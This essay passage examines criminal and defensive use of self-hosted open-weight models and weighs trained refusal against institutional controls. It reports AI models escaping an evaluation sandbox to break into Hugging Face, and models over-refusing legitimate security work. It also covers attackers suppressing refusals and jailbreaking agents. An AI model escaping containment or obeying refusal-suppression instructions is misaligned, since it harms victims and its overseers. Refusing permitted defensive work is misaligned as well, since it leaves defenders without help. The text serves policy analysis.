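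## What misuse and defensive use of self-hosted models has been observed

Many published accounts of criminal AI use come from the companies whose servers the criminals used. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent identities and pass technical interviews. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic also described a criminal who had used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic could describe these cases because the conversations took place on its servers. Z.ai can't write a similar report about people who downloaded GLM-5.2, because it never sees how they use the model.

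### Why few reports do not mean little misuse

Uneven detection can distort the public record of misuse. Suppose 100 gangs use hosted models and another 100 run models themselves. If providers caught 30 of the first group and investigators recovered the model from only two of the second, the record would show 15 times as many gangs using hosted models, although the real numbers are equal.

Investigators can usually establish that a criminal used a self-hosted model only if they have the malware's code, the criminal's machine or settings, or a witness willing to talk. Otherwise they have to infer the use of AI from the intruder's behavior. Mittwald, a German web host, disclosed in November 2026 that hackers had compromised 56 customer projects over eight days. Its managing director thought they had used AI, because only seconds passed between some steps of the attack. But Martin (2026), in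 *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the company gave no other evidence, and ordinary scripts also work faster than people.

More detailed traces can provide stronger evidence that an agent took part. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* analyses a ransomware attack in which some steps looked like the work of a person at a keyboard and others like the work of an AI agent. Microsoft linked the tool CyberStrikeAI to an intrusion at an internet provider. The intruder got into subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). But neither an agent's behaviour nor the name of its tool shows where the model ran, since the same agent program can often send its requests to a company's server or to a private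 one.

Reports also sometimes overstate the use of AI in attacks. Security companies sell protection against new threats and get attention for finding one first, so they have a reason to call an attack AI-powered on weak evidence. One of the best-known early discoveries turned out not to be a crime.

### LameHug and PromptLock

In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, investigated emails to government bodies that carried malware disguised as a ministry document. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the malware sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, which returned commands. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking tools, the malware used these commands to collect documents and system information from the infected computer.

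The model contributed little, because the task descriptions were fixed in advance and a competent programmer could have written the commands instead. The model ran on Hugging Face's servers, so this is a case of open weights on another company's machines (setting B) rather than self-hosting. Hugging Face could therefore have cut the malware off from new commands.

CERT-UA linked the LameHug malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. MITRE lists APT28 as a user of the malware. The model's identity is more certain than the hackers' because the model's name appears in the malware's code.

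A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The Hacker News (2025) reports that PromptLock did use a self-hosted model, gpt-oss-20b (the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss), to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. The ransomware also had instructions for writing a ransom note to suit the files it found.

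Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built it to show that language models could carry out complete attacks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine updated its story to add that the researchers had uploaded the program themselves.

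PromptLock therefore shows that malware can use a local model, but not that criminals were doing so. It also shows how hard attribution is, since ESET mistook an academic experiment for a criminal tool even though it had the code, which named the model and contained its instructions.

### Self-hosted models that strangers can use

Some criminals don't need to run a model themselves, because other people leave theirs open to the internet. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Users can open it to everyone by changing one setting, and many do so without adding a password.

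*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Many appeared only briefly, and 36 per cent were observed only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations. A separate Censys study, *Ollama Drama*, found only about 10,600 exposed copies of the program. One likely reason for the difference is that *Silent Brothers* counted every machine that was reachable at any time in more than nine months.

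Nearly half the machines in the joint study advertised that their models could use tools, so a stranger might be able to do more with them than generate text. But most of the models were probably not very capable. The most common had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 per cent of the versions the researchers saw were compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

At least 201 machines, about 0.1 per cent of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. This figure is a poor guide to how many machines ran modified models, because the researchers could see instructions only on machines that exposed them, and such instructions are unnecessary if someone has already trained the model not to refuse.

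The survey measures the opportunity for misuse, because a scan shows that a machine is reachable but not what people ask it to do. Some evidence of actual use comes from the security company Zenity (2026), which put fake model servers online and caught three operators using them between March and May 2026. Two had connected programs for automated hacking. The third was using OpenAI's Codex agent program for work on websites, with instructions meant to suppress the model's refusals. Zenity found that one of the three operators had a real target, and Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Repeated orders to try again suggested that a person was directing the agent.

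By October, criminals had automated the search for exposed models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that takes over these models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The models run on the victims' computers, and the victims pay for the electricity.

Counts of probes for exposed models include some harmless activity, and a single automated program can produce thousands of probes. The security company GreyNoise recorded 80,469 sessions in 11 days from late December 2025 in which someone probed more than 70 model addresses for a way into commercial services. SecurityWeek reports that GreyNoise thought security researchers or bug hunters were probably behind an earlier campaign.

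Borrowed servers don't fit neatly into any of the four deployment settings. The owner holds the weights and could see the requests but usually doesn't look, while the criminal sees only the answers. The owner can end the misuse in a minute by changing the setting back, but reaching the owner is difficult. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the machines, and many others were on home internet connections, where no security team is responsible for them.

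### Attackers who combine models

Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists five ways in which criminals get to use a model without paying its provider in the normal way:

- buying a criminal model on an underground forum;
- using a website that resells access for bitcoin;
- using free public services;
- finding access keys that programmers have published by mistake;
- using other people's exposed servers.

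Some of the models sold on forums, under names such as WormGPT, are open-weight models that the seller has trained further. Buyers are customers of a hosted service run by a criminal. With this many options, a gang has less reason to spend $16 an hour on its own server, unless it needs a powerful model or particularly wants privacy.

An attacker can combine several models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found four AI coding tools on one hacker's system. The hacker reached Claude Code and Codex through an intermediary that made the traffic harder to trace, but connected to DeepSeek and Qwen directly, possibly because they worried less about being identified by Chinese providers. The hacker had set up Alibaba's Qwen Code tool for models from four Chinese developers but had used it in only two sessions. Unit 42 couldn't confirm everything the hacker had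 done because the settings limited what the tools stored.

This is better evidence than a guess based on speed, but it doesn't establish self-hosting. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights and also run hosted services, so a hacker can use their models without downloading anything. The same uncertainty applies to one of the longest attacks on record with an open-weight model. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports that the research group Malbear Labs traced a two-week campaign to an agent based on DeepSeek. The attacker could have run the model privately, but investigators would need the machine or records of where the agent sent its requests to confirm it.

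The number of attackers may also matter less than it did before AI agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who directed 12 agents against Taiwan's emergency services and other organisations across 11 countries. A few self-hosting criminals could have many victims, so even a complete count of offenders would be a poor measure of the harm.

### Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026

Defenders use self-hosted models too. The best-documented case is an investigation by Hugging Face, the company in Lawfare's argument against banning foreign open-weight models. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend and accessed some internal datasets and passwords. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort real alerts from false ones, detected the intrusion. Investigators had to read the agent's log of more than 17,000 events to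 find out what it had touched.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's investigators first sent the attack log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. A filter that sees only the text can't easily tell whether the sender is launching an attack or investigating one. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware, which helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen passwords and separate real damage from actions meant to distract them. They finished in hours, and Hugging Face says this work would usually take days.

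The comparison with days is Hugging Face's own estimate, since the company did not repeat the job without the model. It also has a commercial interest in open weights. But its account only requires that GLM-5.2 could read the log well enough without refusing, not that it was better than the hosted models. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2's refusals hardly hindered simulated attacks, so the permissiveness that helped Hugging Face would also help an intruder.

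Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an attack. A provider could instead approve defenders in advance, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, so that their requests aren't blocked. But the investigators would still have to send the attacker's data, including the stolen passwords in it, to another company. Hugging Face kept that data on its own systems by using GLM-5.2.

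When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that the intrusion had come from its own models during an evaluation. Uren explains that OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and that the models had escaped from the test environment. The defenders therefore used the open-weight model against an attack by closed models.

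The episode is also good evidence for the reporting problem. Hugging Face had the complete log and skilled investigators, but it learned who the attacker was only after the developer came forward, which a gang hosting its own model would not have done.

### The Belfer Center's predictions about terrorism

So far these cases concern hacking. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, considers a much more serious kind of misuse. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major terrorist attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. Its authors include Stephen Casper, who also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, and Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorists' use of technology. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove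 wrong.

Casper explained the paper in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). A "major" attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage, thresholds that also appear in some AI laws. Casper thinks the model behind such an attack will probably be an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

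This prediction rules out little, since it would be wrong only if terrorists used a well-protected closed model. Testing the prediction would also require rating closed models' safeguards before an attack, because any model that had helped terrorists would look poorly protected afterwards. And if the terrorists ran the model themselves, investigators might never identify it.

The existing evidence about terrorists mostly concerns ordinary chatbots. Juelich interviewed more than 20 former members of both factions of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that they named ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, all of which are available as hosted chatbots. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that members began using AI years ago. Much of this became public through Juelich's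 interviews, which took almost a decade of building trust, so providers' reports can miss misuse on their own servers too.

Terrorists may also have little need for open-weight models as long as hosted ones help them plan attacks. Juelich cites a November finding by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable attack plans when its staff asked. If providers strengthen their safeguards, open-weight models will become more attractive.

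*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that the effects of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. Small models can already do both. A group might therefore get steady help from a self-hosted model for years without coming near the Belfer Center's threshold.

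### What the evidence supports about scale

Published cases establish that hackers use open-weight models against real targets and that strangers take over other people's self-hosted models. They can't show what share of AI-assisted crime involves self-hosting, or whether that share is growing. More reports appeared in 2026 than in 2025, but models also improved and investigators became more likely to look for AI.

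The most useful missing data is a breakdown of AI-assisted crimes by model and by where the model ran. Police and security companies could record both for every case they investigate, and write "unknown" when they can't tell. The number of unknowns would be as important as the other counts, because it would show how much self-hosted misuse those counts could be missing. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, involving at least 11 tools. But arrests and prosecutions often come months or years after the conduct, so records like this are slow to reflect new models.

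Misuse of exposed servers would be easier to estimate. Researchers could multiply the number of exposed machines by the average number of hostile jobs that a decoy attracts in a year. For illustration, an invented rate of one job per machine per year would give 10,600 jobs for the machines in the Censys study and 23,000 for the persistent machines in the SentinelLABS survey. Measuring the real rate would require many decoys that look like ordinary servers, and a way to exclude researchers who are only testing them.

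Neither method would reveal much about a gang that runs a modified model on its own machine. Counts of modified models wouldn't either, because they measure supply rather than use. A survey of convicted cybercriminals, or systematic examination of seized computers, could show how many offenders use such models and whether they could have committed the same crimes without them.

Evidence about defenders is just as incomplete. Hugging Face published its experience, but most companies have no reason to announce that they used a private model to investigate a break-in. Nobody knows how often safeguards on hosted models block legitimate investigators, or how many attacks self-hosted models have helped to stop. Without those figures, a government can't properly compare the harm that open weights do with the harm they prevent.

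## Whether the gap favours trained refusal or institutional controls

No company or state sees what a self-hosting user tells an agent to do, and because the user holds the weights, they can train away the agent's refusal of illegal orders. But it overstates the first fact to conclude that refusal is the only protection left, and the second to conclude that refusal offers no protection. If both conclusions were right, the dispute over law-following AI would make no difference to self-hosted agents.

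Banks, victims and the police can still act wherever the model runs, so the first step is wrong to treat access controls as the only institutional controls. Institutions do lose the chance to step in when the user gives the order. Refusal works at that moment, so it can add protection even where other controls work later.

The second step is an inference from what users can do to what they will do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated offenders. The value of refusal therefore depends on who is using the model.

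### Three kinds of user

A determined offender decides on the crime before choosing a tool, and will spend time or money to find one that works. Refusal fails against this person, even if they have no technical skill. Tse and colleagues divide users into four levels of ability, from ordinary people who rely on published jailbreaks to organisations with the resources of an AI developer. They stress that the levels interact, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

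A casual offender runs the model as downloaded. Some evidence about such people comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, in which Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, covering over 15 years. They found that most AI use involved mainstream products rather than tools built for crime, and they report encouraging signs that safeguards are limiting new kinds of harm. Unskilled offenders got little out of AI coding assistants because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted.

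This suggests that many casual offenders do run into refusals, and that some give up. But the study leaves out organised crime groups and state hackers, and it appeared in March 2026, before the year's strongest open-weight models. Offenders who rely on ready-made scripts will probably copy a modified model too once someone on the forum recommends one, so the partial protection that refusal gives against casual offenders may not last.

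The third kind of user is lawful but has an agent that would break the law to reach a goal. For example, a small firm might ask its agent to find new customers, and the agent might collect personal data illegally. The Institute for Law & AI includes this case in its definition of law-following AI, which covers refusing both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that even a principal who wants the agent to follow the law strictly can't be sure it will, because nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably do what its principal intends.

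Training an agent to avoid illegal means should last longest with this user, who has no reason to remove training that keeps the firm out of court. *EU-Agent-Bench* showed that this training is still weak, but if a developer improves it, lawful users will receive and keep the improvement.

Institutions can also reach lawful users more easily than offenders. A firm with an address, assets and perhaps a licence to lose has good reason to choose an agent that obeys the law. But liability has a limit. An agent that uses criminal means to carry out an innocent request may behave so much worse than its principal that holding the principal fully responsible would be unjust, as the institute's workshop report notes.

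Even lawful users can lose the protection. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records may damage the safeguards without noticing. The workshop report observes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. A user annoyed by an agent that objects to every trivial breach might install a modified copy, which would probably also be less likely to refuse to help with serious crimes.

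### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these groups affect the total. Suppose 1,000 people want to use an agent for a crime. Twenty per cent self-host, and 75 per cent of those run a modified model that never refuses. Access controls stop 90 per cent of hosted attempts. Refusal stops 80 per cent of attempts on unmodified models, whether or not access controls would also have stopped them. All other attempts succeed.

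| | Hosted | Self-hosted, unmodified | Self-hosted, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 800 | 50 | 150 |
| Left after access controls | 80 | 50 | 150 |
| Left after refusal | 16 | 10 | 150 |

So 16 hosted and 160 self-hosted attempts succeed, 176 in all. Without access controls, 320 would succeed, and without refusal, 280 would. Access controls therefore prevent more crimes overall than refusal does (144 against 104), but they prevent none among self-hosters, where refusal prevents 40.

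Now suppose that providers improve their access controls until they stop 99 per cent of hosted attempts. Fewer than two hosted attempts succeed instead of 16, which saves about 14. But stricter checks may also persuade some offenders to leave. If the share who self-host rises from 20 to 30 per cent, and the newcomers behave like the existing self-hosters, then

$$\underbrace{700 \times 0.01 \times 0.2}_{\text{hosted}} + \underbrace{225 + 75 \times 0.2}_{\text{self-hosted}} \approx 241$$

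The stricter controls work exactly as intended on everyone who stays, and yet the total rises from 176 to 241.

Other changes to the same starting point have quite different effects:

| Change | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 176 |
| Access controls stop 99% of hosted attempts, and nobody moves | 162 |
| Access controls stop 99%, and self-hosting rises to 30% | 241 |
| Refusal stops 99% of what it meets | 151 |
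| Only half of self-hosters run a modified model | 136 |
| Banks, victims and police stop 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded | 158 |

The largest reduction comes from lowering the number of self-hosters who use modified models. Institutions have some influence over this, because removing models from hosting platforms is a significant barrier for many casual offenders, according to Bengio and colleagues. Tamper resistance would also lower that number if it worked. In this example, then, institutional controls are useful among self-hosters partly because they keep refusal in place for more people.

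### Which assumptions drive the result

The most important assumption is how many offenders switch to self-hosting. In the example, switching from a strictly controlled hosted model raises an offender's chance of success from almost zero to 80 per cent. If just 18 people switched, about 2 per cent of the hosted group, they would cancel the benefit of the stricter controls. Nobody has measured how many offenders would switch.

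Newcomers who have only just left a hosted service may also be less likely than existing self-hosters to remove the new model's refusals. But even if none of the 100 newcomers removed them, the total would be 181, still slightly more than before the controls became stricter.

The example also assumes that a self-hosted agent is as capable as a hosted one. If weaker models meant that only half of the self-hosted attempts that got past refusal succeeded, the total would rise from 96 to 121 after the move. The increase would be smaller, but the stricter controls would still do more harm than good.

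Whether access controls fail independently of refusal matters more. A request worded to get past the model's refusal may also get past the provider's filters. Suppose access controls catch only half of the hosted attempts that get past refusal, so that 80 succeed instead of 16 and the total rises to 240. Raising the catch rate for those attempts to 99 per cent would stop 78 of the 80, which almost exactly offsets the same move to self-hosting. Stricter access controls are therefore more useful when the existing ones overlap heavily with refusal.

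The example's 80 per cent refusal rate is generous. Models refused 57 per cent of requests outright in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes the pilot's results as poor. At 57 per cent, the total would be 206.

Hosted models can lose their refusals too. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes this point in response to the argument that testing open-weight models is useless because users can remove the safeguards. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can also remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, compromised a hosted OpenAI model. Unlike with open-weight models, though, the provider can inspect the training examples and delete the modified model.

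Finally, the example treats all crimes as equally serious. The 150 people with modified models commit most of the 176 successful crimes, and they are also the most likely to have planned carefully. If their crimes are worse than average, the example overstates how useful refusal is.

### Whether restricting access undermines safety

Gomes argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. The essay is mainly about restrictions on open-weight models, but the same mechanism applies in the worked example. Under the first of the three policies it compares, governments only restrict access, and users go to informal channels and offshore providers, where nobody can audit them. Under the second, governments also subsidise access to monitored services, so more users stay where they can be audited. The third, which Gomes prefers,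 leaves weights widely available and builds checks into the chips that run them.

The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their employers had prohibited. But those tools were other companies' services, not self-hosted models. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, which shows that buyers will evade hardware controls. Neither case shows how many criminals would run their own model if a provider asked for identification.

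The reasons lawful businesses give for moving are clearer. Resilient Cyber's *How America Talked Itself Into Chinese*, a newsletter article from July 2026, lists the attractions of GLM-5.2 after the American order against Anthropic's models: it was about as good as those models for ordinary coding, six times cheaper, and out of reach of any government order to switch it off. These businesses don't appear in the worked example because they aren't trying to commit crimes. But some of their agents will break the law without being asked, and after the move there is no provider to notice.

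Lawfare goes further, arguing that governments should put less effort into mandatory safeguards on hosted models and prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Preparation is sensible because better defences work against every attacker, but the prospect of displacement is a poor reason to weaken existing controls on hosted models. In the worked example, relaxing access controls from 90 to 80 per cent would let 16 more hosted attempts succeed. About 21 self-hosters would have to return to hosted models to offset that, and someone who already has a private model that never refuses has little reason to do so.

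The displacement argument does support taking care over how a provider tightens its controls. A filter that rarely interrupts honest customers gives them little reason to leave, whereas a nationality check or a sudden shutdown affects everyone. Offenders will notice either kind of control, but some will keep trying to misuse hosted models because of the cost and weaker abilities of self-hosted ones.

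Gomes's own solution would leave most of the problem in place. One of the first rules Gomes proposes would make chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size, but removing refusals takes far too little computing to reach that threshold. Gomes also accepts that some people will keep evading oversight even if a supervised alternative exists, and in the worked example those people commit most of the crimes.

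### The marginal-risk argument

Another objection is that a new open-weight model changes little, because offenders already have older models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. On this view, the right measure is marginal risk. If 150 of the 160 successful self-hosters in the example could have managed with an older model, the new model adds ten crimes.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a framework for assessing misuse. They found that earlier studies often disagreed because those studies made different assumptions and examined different parts of the problem. They also concluded that existing research could not establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two years later, Casper and colleagues still described the added risk compared with closed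 models as unclear.

The answer depends heavily on what the open-weight model is compared with. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss for OpenAI, they compared it with a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing. They treated this version as the most an attacker could get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking questions. Real attackers probably get less, so the comparison may understate what a downloadable model adds. Their comparison with other open-weight models is biased towards overstating what gpt-oss adds, because they trained gpt-oss for misuse but tested the others as released.

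Marginal risk also accumulates, even when each increase seems too small to be worth preventing. If each new release raises the number of successful self-hosted attempts by 5 per cent, 160 becomes 168 after one release and 261 after ten. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model. They also want an outside audit and the most intensive testing for a release that exceeds the best closed models, but only simple checks for one well below them.

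The same reasoning applies to refusal. Once a capable model without refusals is public, training refusal into the next one protects people only from offenders who don't switch to the first. A developer who uses marginal risk to justify publishing a model should accept that the model's refusals may have a small marginal benefit too. Lawful users are again the exception, because they aren't looking for a model that breaks the law and benefit from a better-behaved one whatever else is available.

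### What refusals cost defenders

Refusals can stop people trying to prevent crime. Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 for this reason. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with 2,390 legitimate requests from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or evaded 12.2 per cent of the requests. The rate was 43.8 per cent for making systems harder to attack, 34.3 per cent for analysing malware and zero for reading logs.

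The wording of a request greatly affected whether models refused it. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the others. Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of those that didn't. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent. The models may have learned that people who insist they have permission are often lying.

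These figures come from 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), so they are weak evidence of how often current models refuse. Refusals could still be a bigger problem for agents than for people, since a person can reword a question while an agent may fail. If an agent had to make ten such requests, each with an independent 12.2 per cent chance of refusal, it would finish without a refusal only 27 per cent of the time.

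Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders, because attackers can use models that don't refuse. That is true of determined attackers, but Hughes and colleagues found that many offenders use mainstream products, so refusals hinder them too. A security team that keeps running into refusals may also install a modified model, leaving its agent with weaker safeguards on every other task.

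Better legal reasoning wouldn't solve this by itself. Testing a network for weaknesses is lawful if the network's owner has agreed and usually a crime if not, so a law-following agent needs to know whether the owner agreed. A provider can approve a security company in advance, but a self-hosted agent has only the user's word. Unless a third party can vouch for the user, the agent must either refuse honest defenders or risk helping attackers. In such cases, refusal works well only with help from an institution.

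### Whether a duty could bind anyone offshore

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest legal duties that might require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, and might make a company strictly liable if an agent it offers to others breaks the law. A court can't easily enforce such duties against a developer, host or user in a country that won't cooperate.

A duty on developers has the best chance of mattering offshore, because if a developer in a cooperative country trains a model to follow the law, a copy on an offshore server starts with the same training. Lawful users and some casual offenders will leave that training in place, even though no court can reach them. O'Keefe and colleagues also think that rules which apply before any harm occurs suit developers better than private users, since developers are far fewer and can bear the cost more easily.

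This doesn't help if the developer is also out of reach. An American or European law could still influence a foreign developer that wants American or European customers, but it would not bind one that gives its weights away and sells nothing. Voluntary standards may do more in that case. Z.ai helped to write a risk framework for open-weight models and let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, though no foreign court made it do either. But a developer can drop a voluntary practice whenever a competitor's release puts it under pressure to publish sooner.

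An agent that works across borders also has to determine whose law to follow. Fraud and extortion are crimes almost everywhere, so a developer could train agents to refuse them in every country. Laws on speech, copyright and personal data vary much more, so an agent trained to follow one country's laws might refuse work that is legal where its user lives.

Some rules can work without binding the offshore operator. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that if an agent that doesn't follow the law persuades someone to sign a bad contract, the victim should be able to cancel it. An operator who tried to enforce the contract in the victim's country would then lose, wherever the agent ran. The rule would do little for someone who had already paid in cryptocurrency.
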